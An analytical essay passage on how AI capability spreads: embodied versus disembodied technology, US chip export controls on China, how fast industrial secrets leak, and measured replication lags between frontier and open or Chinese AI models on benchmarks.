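where *k* is capital, *l* is labour and *z* is the state of technology. When *z* rises, a thirty-year-old machine becomes more productive along with a new one, so all progress is disembodied. Solow soon criticised this assumption himself. In a 1960 paper that Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote at length, he wrote that it treated all technical progress as "something like time-and-motion study". Solow (2001), in *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”*, later gave the example of jet engines, which could not raise productivity until airlines bought jets.

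In his 1960 model, progress works only through investment. If *i* is spending on new equipment, *q* is how much effective equipment a unit of spending buys, and λ is the share of equipment that wears out each year, then

d*k*/d*t* = *qi* − λ*k*.

Better technology raises *q*, but this has an effect only if someone invests. If *q* doubles once and spending stays the same, the stock of effective equipment eventually doubles too, as new machines replace old ones. At the wear rate that Greenwood and Jovanovic use, 12.4 percent a year, half of the gain arrives in about five and a half years. The gap closes exponentially, as in the diffusion models, but the speed depends on how fast machines wear out, so there is a delay even if everyone understands the new machines perfectly.

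Firms may wait even longer because they have already paid for their old equipment. American railways got their first diesel locomotive in 1925, but diesels did not make up half the locomotives in use until 1951 or 1952. The vintages in Comin and Hobijn's adoption-lag model are embodied in the same sense.

Output per hour at the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States grew 2.3 percent a year between 1836 and 1856, or by more than half in total, even though the mill added no equipment. This is an example of disembodied progress. Presumably the mill's workers and managers got better at running the same machines. Disembodied technology can therefore spread slowly. A firm can use it as soon as someone there has learned it, but the learning may take anywhere from an afternoon to twenty years.

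Solow also noted that embodiment matters little if users can cheaply retrofit old capital with new technology, which he had heard was common in chemical engineering. AI algorithms are close to the extreme case of easy retrofitting, because a developer can often try a new training method on its existing chips by changing some code.

### How much growth came through equipment

Embodiment is hard to detect in ordinary growth data. If an economy grows steadily, the average age of its equipment hardly changes, and output follows the same path as it would with disembodied progress. Solow recalled that economists found his idea of embodiment plausible but mostly ignored it for decades because they could not see its effects.

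Interest revived when economists began to measure embodied progress from prices. If the technology for making equipment improves, equipment becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. Economists have to adjust the price for quality. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) compares a 1970 IBM mainframe with a personal computer from the late 1990s. The price of a machine fell from $4.7 million to under $1,000, a factor of less than 5,000. But the newer machine was 13 times as fast, so the price of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about 62,000.

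Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used this approach and concluded that better equipment accounted for the major part of postwar American growth. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the exercise with the same structure. Quality-adjusted equipment became 4 percent cheaper each year relative to consumer goods, so *q* grew 4 percent a year, while disembodied technology, *z*, improved by 0.38 percent. Equipment's share of income was 0.17, and the model gives

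growth = (0.38 + 0.17 × 4)/0.70,

or about 1.5 percent a year. Dividing by 0.70 allows for the extra investment that higher output makes possible. Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63 percent of growth to better equipment and 35 percent to disembodied progress. The Cleveland Fed economists used a slower fall in equipment prices, 3.2 percent a year, and also counted improvements in buildings. They attributed 37 percent of growth to equipment, 15 percent to buildings and 48 percent to disembodied progress.

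On either estimate, a country that learned everything Americans knew but could buy only old kinds of equipment and buildings would have missed at least half of the growth. The estimates assume that falling prices reflect better technology and not, for example, shrinking profit margins. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, found that the price declines were heavily concentrated in a few categories, most notably computers. Prices in most categories changed little, so the total decline depends a good deal on how economists combine the categories. The shares are therefore less certain for the economy as a whole, but computers are the category that matters for AI.

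### How computers crossed borders

*Cross-Country Technology Diffusion* (Caselli and Coleman, 2001) studies the spread of computers between 1970 and 1990. It calls computers "a clear case of embodied technology", since a country cannot adopt them without installing them. Few countries had good records of computer investment, but most had no computer industry, so they imported roughly what they installed. The paper therefore measures adoption by imports of computer equipment per worker, using trade statistics.

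Computer adoption was very uneven. In 1990 the median country imported $5 worth of computer equipment per worker, and the highest figure was over $1,100. Caselli and Coleman estimated how these imports varied with a country's income, education, trade and other characteristics. They repeated the analysis using only countries that reported no computer exports, because a country that made its own computers could have many and import few.

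Countries that invested more overall also invested more in computers, as Solow's model predicts, but education and contact with advanced producers mattered too. Among all countries, 10 percent more investment per worker was associated with 2 to 3 percent more computer investment, and among countries without computer exports, with 6 to 9 percent more. Each additional percentage point of the labour force with more than primary schooling was associated with about 1 percent more computer investment. Countries that imported 10 percent more manufactured goods per worker from OECD members invested about 6 percent more in computers, and computers were too small a part of those imports to explain the result. Caselli and Coleman think that buyers learned what computers could do from foreign products and the people who came with them.

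These results come mainly from comparing different countries. When Caselli and Coleman compared each country only with itself over time, almost none of the factors had a detectable effect. Educated, open countries may therefore have bought more computers for some other reason.

Price is another obstacle to the spread of embodied technology. *Solow vs. Solow*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that machines cost more in poor countries and that a model with embodied technology better explains the link between machine prices and income. A poor country that pays more for each machine gets less new technology for the same spending, even if its engineers are equally skilled.

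### Chips that a country may not buy

The buyers in Caselli and Coleman's study lacked money, education or contacts. Chinese AI developers have skilled staff and, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), plenty of cheap energy. Their main difficulty is that the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

China could make its own chips, but chipmaking also requires embodied technology. Chinese manufacturers cannot get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips use. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

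These percentages compare two companies' new output, so they don't measure China's and America's shares of AI computing. They leave out the chips China already has and the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. For the two countries as a whole, Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so its choice of figures deserves some caution.

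Chinese developers also get American chips by evading the controls or using gaps in them. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The law covered the sale of chips but not their rental.

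Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Embodied technology normally has to enter a country before it can be used there, but with rented chips only data has to cross the border. Measuring adoption by imports, as Caselli and Coleman did, would therefore miss all of this remote computing.

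The American government tried to close this route in November 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that new rules restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to Singh, they require companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain export licences for such chips. They also cover data centres elsewhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries, and they take effect on 19 November.

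If China lost a quarter of its AI computing and could not replace it, an American advantage of 5 to 1 would become 6.7 to 1. The real effect will probably be smaller, because earlier controls leaked and some of the rented capacity may survive. Developers would also keep any models they had already trained on the lost chips.

New chips need buildings and power as well, so a country that obtained export licences tomorrow could not use the chips right away.

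### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Researchers measure an algorithm's value by how much computing it saves. If an old method needs computing *C* to produce a model and a new one needs only *C*/*f* to produce an equally good model, the gain is *f*. When *f* is the same at every scale, a small developer saves the same proportion as a large one, and the algorithm closely fits the definition of disembodied technology.

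Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether *f* is constant. They trained small language models with and without various innovations, such as newer ways of normalising the numbers inside a network or encoding the order of words. Most of these reduced the computing needed by less than half, and removing four later transformer improvements at once made almost no difference to how fast models improved with scale. A follower with few chips would have gained proportionally as much from these improvements as the leader did.

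The transformer's advantage over the LSTM again grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2017 gives a saving of about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain that depends on scale, which comes from dividing computing better between model size and training data. In 2020 an influential OpenAI paper recommended using extra computing mostly for bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow equally. The correction mattered little for small models, but at the scale of 2023 models it reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7.

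Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 made training about 3,360 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the typical scale of notable models in 2023. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be only 20-fold. The transformer and the new division of computing between model size and data account for 88 percent of the larger gain, measured in logarithms. Both ideas were public, but developers with little computing power missed most of the benefit.

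Their estimates also show that followers with less computing gain less from the same idea. If computing grows about 4.1-fold a year, as budgets for notable models did, the advantage of a modern transformer over the LSTM grows about 63 percent a year. This implies that the gain rises roughly with the 0.35 power of computing, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would get 45 percent of the leader's gain.

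Before the transformer, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would have been behind by a factor of 10 in computing. Once both have adopted the transformer, the leader's advantage grows to about 22-fold, measured by the computing an LSTM would need for the same performance. The follower still needs only ten times as many chips to catch up. A scale-dependent idea therefore widens the capability gap caused by a given chip shortage without increasing the number of chips needed to close it.

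The 63 percent growth comes from using the same algorithm with more computing power and requires no new ideas. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage. Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying chips. Algorithms that benefit from more computing in this way spread like disembodied technology but, like Solow's jets, yield gains only with investment. If they are typical, export controls on chips also reduce what a follower gains from ideas whose spread nobody can control.

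The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues scaled had 29 million parameters, so their estimates for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the experiments. At the 2023 scale, their figures imply that a transformer with the better balance of model size and data is about 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM, while the trend behind the 20,000-fold figure in Epoch AI's essay implies several thousand times. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent either way. But they did not test better data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

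### Methods tied to hardware and practice

The usefulness of some algorithms depends on the type of chip as well as how many chips are available. Flash Attention, a widely used way of running transformers, saves time and energy by arranging the calculations to suit the chip's memory. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so Gundlach and colleagues' measure does not count the saving. A developer can read how Flash Attention works, but would probably have to rewrite and retune the code for a Huawei chip. Other methods split a model across many chips and have little value to someone with only a few.

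Developers also need practical knowledge that papers tend to leave out. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older training procedure when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Researchers had long thought the procedure was inherently inferior for transformers, but later work found that it performed almost as well with the right settings. Such settings are disembodied knowledge, but finding them takes many training runs. Similarly, the mistaken advice of 2020 was based on extrapolation from models that were too small, and researchers needed larger experiments to discover the error.

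If much of this knowledge comes from practice, a shortage of chips slows learning as well as training, because teams learn what goes wrong in very large training runs by doing them. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a similar effect in factories, from a study of 2,000 firms in which learning raised a plant's productivity by 15 percent over its first fourteen years. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for large training runs, so we can only guess how much knowledge a follower lacks because it has had less practice. A follower might also gain some of this knowledge faster by hiring people who have already done such runs.

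### Whether scarcity makes followers more efficient

Export controls might backfire if a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to find better algorithms. The argument has some force, because a developer that cannot buy more computing has few ways to improve its models besides improving its algorithms. Many useful innovations also work at small scale, so a follower can discover them without a huge cluster. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the shortage, and Alibaba has made rapid savings on its Qwen models.

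It is hard to tell how much of this came from scarcity. Alibaba reportedly rents restricted chips abroad, and Chinese developers distil American models, which saves computing power without any new algorithm. Rich developers also have a reason to economise, because a method that halves the cost of training saves the most money for whoever spends the most on it.

Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of computing but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need computing. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also say that a lack of chips is one of their main constraints. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support Anthropic, because the largest gains came from ideas that work best at scale. A researcher with a small cluster might reject such an idea because it looks unimpressive at that size. However, a follower can copy the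 ideas that the leader has already shown to work at scale, and use its own experiments to look for savings that work on small clusters.

Any savings a follower finds are also non-rival. If a Chinese developer publishes an efficient method, its advantage lasts only until American developers apply the method to their larger stock of chips. For scarcity to help a follower catch up, the follower would need to keep its discoveries secret, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

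## How fast research knowledge leaks between rival firms

A secret method is worth more the longer it stays secret. Economists' estimates of how long secrets last among ordinary manufacturers are in months, far closer to the figures people quote for AI than Comin and Hobijn's 45 years. The best-known evidence is a 1985 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who collected data from 100 American firms in thirteen industries. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

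The usually cited 12 to 18 months therefore covers only how long rivals took to learn of a firm's decision to develop a product or process, counted from the decision. The year they took to learn the details is counted from when the product or process first existed. If development took three years, rivals would hear of the project during the second year and understand the result by the end of the fourth.

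Mansfield's 1985 figures show when rivals learned that a project existed and how its result worked, but not when they could make the product themselves. A rival can know that something works without knowing how, and even a rival that knows how may be unable to do it. For example, the Americans could not yet build Britain's jet engine when they had just received the plans.

The survey relies on the firms' own reports, and no firm can observe what its rivals' engineers understand. A manager could miss a leak that no rival acted on, or mistake a rival's independent discovery for a leak. The survey is therefore good evidence that secrets lasted about a year rather than decades, but weaker evidence on whether they lasted twelve months or eight.

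### The cost and time of imitation

Mansfield had already studied how long rivals took to make a product themselves, in a 1981 paper with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They asked major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States about 48 new products. An imitator had appeared for 34 of these, and the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take for the other 14.

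Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost, on average, 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. Both figures varied a lot between products. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator needed.

For about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, even though the imitation was no better. In many of these cases, the innovator had learned things from long experience with similar products that its patents did not disclose. So rivals could understand such a product and still have to repeat most of the work of developing it.

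Mansfield and his colleagues measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its product went on sale. Their 70 percent figure therefore leaves out the time before the imitator started, and how far the imitator lags behind the innovator also depends on when it starts. Suppose an innovator spends four years on a product and an imitator needs 2.8. If the imitator starts a year after the launch, when the product's workings have typically leaked, it will be 3.8 years behind. If it starts when it hears of the project, 15 months after the innovator began, it will launch within weeks of the innovator, though this is probably too optimistic because the imitator would have no finished product to examine.

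Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of their launch. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 percent. The increase was about 30 percent for drugs, whose composition is often easy to determine, and about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

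AI training methods are processes, unlike most of these 48 innovations. A customer can test a model thoroughly without learning how its developer trained it. Firms in Mansfield's other research were more protective of processes than of products. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports how seven major chemical companies expected to exploit their research abroad. They planned to use foreign subsidiaries in 72 percent of projects for new products, but in only 17 percent of those for new processes. In the other 83 percent, they planned to export the goods. They thought a process was harder to control once it was abroad and harder to protect because illegal copying was more difficult to detect.

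AI developers do something similar when they sell access to a model over the internet and keep the training method secret. If processes are easier to protect, the results for the 48 products may understate how hard training methods are to imitate. But the time needed to imitate a manufactured product includes building a plant, and a developer that already has enough chips can skip the equivalent step.

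### What a patent citation measures

Patent citations let economists study far more inventions than Mansfield could ask about, but they measure imitation less directly. Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Flows of Knowledge from Universities and Federal Labs*, collected about 480,000 patents granted between 1977 and 1993 that cited earlier patents by American companies, universities and government laboratories. A patent was most likely to be cited about five years after it was granted.

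These five years are not the time that knowledge takes to spread. Jaffe and Trajtenberg modelled the chance that a later patent cites an earlier one as

*p* = α*e*^(−β₁*L*)(1 − *e*^(−β₂*L*)),

where *L* is the number of years between the two grants. The constant α adjusts for differences in how often patents cite and receive citations, β₁ is the rate at which inventions become obsolete, and β₂ is the rate at which knowledge of them spreads. The term in brackets has the same form as the probability of arrival in the Eaton–Kortum model.

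They estimated β₁ at about 0.2 a year and β₂ at about 0.000004. With β₂ so small, the term in brackets is almost exactly β₂*L*. The chance of a citation is then proportional to *Le*^(−β₁*L*), which peaks after 1/β₁, or about five years. The timing of the peak therefore depends on how fast inventions become obsolete and hardly at all on β₂. Read literally, β₂ would mean that knowledge takes an average of about 260,000 years to arrive. The estimate is so low because any one patent is very unlikely to cite any other, and this effect cannot be separated from slow diffusion using these data. By the same formula, citations in electronics peak after about four years because patents in that field become obsolete faster, so the earlier peak is not evidence that electronics knowledge spreads faster.

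The lag also includes the time the citing inventor spent on research and the time the patent office took to process the application. The inventor may have known about the earlier invention for years, or may never have heard of it, since patent examiners add citations that the applicant left out.

The table shows what each of these measures times.

| Evidence | Start | End | What the rival has by then | Typical result |
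|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, decisions | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals learn of the decision | Knowledge that the project exists | 12 to 18 months |
| Mansfield, workings | The product or process exists | Rivals learn the details | Knowledge of how it works | About a year |
| Mansfield, imitation | An imitator begins research | Its product goes on sale | Ability to make it | 70% of the innovator's time |
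| Jaffe and Trajtenberg | A patent office grants a patent | It grants a later patent that cites the earlier one | Usually, an invention that builds on it | Most often about 5 years |

Citations are more useful for comparing groups of inventors, because many of these problems affect all groups alike. One year after an American patent was granted, foreign inventors were 42 to 56 percent less likely to cite it than American inventors were. After twenty years, they were 20 to 36 percent less likely, except for Japanese inventors, who remained 56 percent less likely. Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, found that citations, especially early ones, cluster even within metropolitan areas. Knowledge therefore seems to spread first to people nearby.

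*International Knowledge Flows* (Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 1998) found that patents belonging to the same firm were more likely to cite each other, and did so sooner, than patents belonging to different firms. Inventors in the same country were 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite each other than inventors in different countries.

Economists disagree about whether distance matters as much as it used to. *Is Distance Dying at Last?* (Griffith and Lee, 2007) used over two million citations from 1975 to 1999 and found that the delay at national borders had declined, almost to nothing in information technology and pharmaceuticals. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, by Kwon, Lee and colleagues, compared patents with matched controls up to 2015 and found that citations had become more local since the 1980s, both within and between countries. These results may conflict less than they seem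 to, because the first concerns how soon citations come and the second where they come from. Still, they make it risky to assume that borders no longer slow the spread of technical knowledge.

### Engineers who talk and engineers who leave

A lot of practical knowledge reaches rivals through people. von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, describes an engineer who needs unpublished know-how that the firm lacks. The engineer can develop it, which may be slow and expensive, or ask another specialist. The specialists most likely to know often work for competitors with similar products. Such conversations can pass on how something works, but they may not be enough to teach a method that takes months of practice.

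Hiring a specialist transfers more knowledge. In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used patent citations to trace important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers who moved between firms influenced how it spread locally. People often change employers without changing cities, which helps explain why citations cluster near their source. Hiring can also carry ideas across borders. Kim, Lee and Marschke, in *International Knowledge Flows*, matched inventors to American drug and semiconductor firms and found that these firms increasingly employed or worked with researchers who had foreign experience.

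Californian law makes it easier for employees to join a rival, because the state's courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid such moves for some time after an employee leaves. In 2006 Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers often, which suggests the law had some effect. But in other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than workers outside the state, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

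An employer can still sue a rival that uses its patented technology. Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied semiconductor firms and found that a reputation for enforcing patents aggressively could significantly reduce the value a firm lost when employees left, according to SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation. This deterrent is presumably weaker for an AI developer that has kept its methods secret instead of patenting them, although the developer may be able to sue over trade secrets.

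These studies show that knowledge moves with staff, but they do not measure how long the transfer takes. An engineer who changes jobs could tell the new employer on the first day that a method works and how it works. The employer might need much longer to use it, because a large training run depends on many people who each know only part of it. Measuring the lag would require the dates when the old and new employers each got the method working, not just a count of staff moves between AI laboratories.

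### Publication and its absence

Machine-learning researchers commonly post papers online before peer review. Every rival can then learn how a method works on the same day, though not every rival will be able to use it. OpenAI learned about Google's transformer this way.

Leading developers now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data set construction and training method. The report did include test results, so rivals learned what was possible but not how to achieve it. That helps them somewhat, because a laboratory can spend more on a goal with less risk once it knows the goal is reachable. Rivals with customer access can also distil the model by training their own models on its outputs.

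Mansfield's results suggest that secrecy would delay rivals by about a year if AI methods leaked like industrial ones. A year is short for a chemical company whose plant will run for decades, but it is three times the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models. To stay only four months behind, developers of open models must learn some secret methods in less than a year or make up for them with published ideas, their own research or the outputs of the leader's models.

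### Citations between American and Chinese AI patents

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to study how AI knowledge flows between the two countries. This required identifying which patents concern AI. The classifier behind an existing US Patent and Trademark Office data set had missed more than 60 percent of AI patents in tests, and about 60 percent of the patents it labelled as AI were not. Fang and colleagues trained a new classifier that found 91 percent of the AI patents in its tests, and about 97 percent of the patents it selected did concern AI. It identified about 877,000 American AI patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 652,000 Chinese ones granted from 2010 to 2023.

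One study found little evidence that AI research in the United States and China is separating. Chinese inventors rely heavily on recent American work at the frontier, whereas American inventors cite Chinese patents more selectively, and more heavily outside the core areas of AI. Each group therefore learns from the other, but Chinese inventors depend on this more.

This patent evidence shows who builds on whose inventions, but not how many months Chinese developers need to learn an American method. It also reveals little about the laboratories that matter most to a takeoff forecast, because large companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominate the American patents, and patents granted by 2023 cannot cover the methods behind today's best models. Knowledge also passes between the two countries through espionage, but there is little data on it because thieves hide it and victims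 may not notice it.

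## How long AI developers take to match the frontier

A replication lag is the time between a developer first achieving a capability and a rival building a system that matches it. Researchers measure it using benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They choose a score, find the dates when the leader and the follower first reached it, and average the difference over many scores. Unlike patents and surveys, which show when rivals learned something, benchmarks show when they could do it.

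Measuring how long developers take to match the frontier requires a scale that covers both old and new models, because developers stop reporting results on benchmarks that have become too easy. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides such a scale by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score.

### A worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on the index, on 7 August 2025. The first open-weight model to beat it in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so the replication lag at a score of 150 is 256 days, or 8.4 months. The same calculation gives lags of 7.2 months for OpenAI's earlier model o1 and 9.4 months for o3. The average of the three lags is 8.3 months.

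At a score of 151, the lag is much shorter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that level, scoring 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it five months later. The frontier rises in steps because developers release models every few weeks or months, so the measured lag depends on whether the chosen score falls just above or just below a step. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the releases. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 behind by 6.8 months.

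Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over days instead of scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is a calendar lag, which grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

The measured lag depends a good deal on the test of significance. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. An open model that is probably somewhat worse can therefore count as equal. If Kimi K2.6 counts as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led until early February 2026, its lag on release falls to about two and a half months.

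When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these scores support.

### Current estimates

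The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyberattack tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models across several fields, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The table gives their results alongside Epoch's.

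| Follower and leader | Models or period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
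| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Chinese and American models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Chinese and American models | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 | CAISI |

Epoch AI's two figures for open models do not show that the lag grew. The earlier figure has a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and is an average over scores, not days. The lag also varied a lot within that period. By Epoch's ratings, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

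The Chinese lag is twice as long as the earlier open-model lag, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. This is partly because Epoch AI counted Chinese and American models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The Chinese figure also leaves out Llama, which was open but American. At the long end of the range, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came 14 months after GPT-4's release.

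CAISI borrows its method from the design of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated the ability of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a method that accounts for some tasks being much harder than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 200 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

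CAISI may have an interest in finding Chinese models behind, because one purpose of its parent agency, NIST, is to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and AISI's estimates for the same two models are fairly close to CAISI's.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, where it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as a lack of cyber skill.

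### Five lags for one model

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, trails the frontier vary widely with the choice of test. Five comparisons put the lag anywhere from two months or less to almost seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the longest estimate, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Comparison | Closest American model | Months behind |
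|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

All these figures compare groups of developers. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, a DeepSeek model replaced it in April 2026, and Z.ai had the best open model by June. The lag of the best Chinese model at each date is therefore shorter than the average lag of any one of these companies.

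The closed developers also trail one another, but by much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 slightly outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro was released. OpenAI could hardly have studied Google's model and built an equal one in that time, so the two companies must have developed their models in parallel. A short replication lag is therefore not evidence of fast copying, because the rival may have started long before it saw the leader's result.

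### The reproduction of GPT-3

Early lags were longer. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Cottier (2022) studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful and published attempt to explicitly replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after GPT-3.

Cottier concluded that limited access to computing power had slowed other developers most, followed by a shortage of people with machine-learning and engineering skills. Sponsors helped some groups get computing power. For example, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model similar in size to GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer. Most developers in the study changed GPT-3's design instead of copying it exactly.

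Epoch AI's estimates of training computing fit this account. Meta used almost 40 percent more computing to train OPT-175B than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier, so waiting had not reduced the amount it used. By contrast, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in January 2026 with about 9 percent of the training computing, although Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

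Publication dates overstate how long some rivals took. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which did better than GPT-3 on most tests, by December 2020, but did not publish it until a year later. Its replication lag was about seven months measured to the end of training and eighteen months measured to publication.

### Which way the biases run

A lag between release dates is wrong whenever the leader and follower wait for different lengths of time before releasing their models. If the leader has a model for *r*ₗ months before release and the follower has one for *r*ₓ months, then

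lag in capability = lag in releases + *r*ₗ − *r*ₓ.

If the leader waits six months after training a model to release it and the follower waits one, a four-month gap between releases means the follower finished training nine months after the leader. Outsiders rarely know how long either waited. A leader that spends longer on safety tests, or uses a model internally before selling it, will seem less far ahead than it is. DeepMind's delay with Gopher made it seem further behind than it was, because DeepMind was then the follower.

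Leading developers may also never release their best models, or may restrict them so much that few public results exist. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for this, and warns that its index can then place the frontier too low. CAISI's test of the ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser shows how much one model can matter. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38, and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Without Mythos Preview, the frontier on this test would be GPT-5.5's 41 percent.

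Developers behind the frontier have a reason to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, since good scores are cheap advertising. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches models about two months older. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, and the difference comes mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, reported only the tests it did well on, or both.

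The same pattern appears on a less familiar test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But open developers may care less about images, so the gap does not prove that they tune their models to other tests.

A test that has become too easy understates the lag between developers. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Mythos Preview 95, but on the private software test they scored 42 and 80. An average that includes many nearly perfect scores will make the follower look closer than it is.

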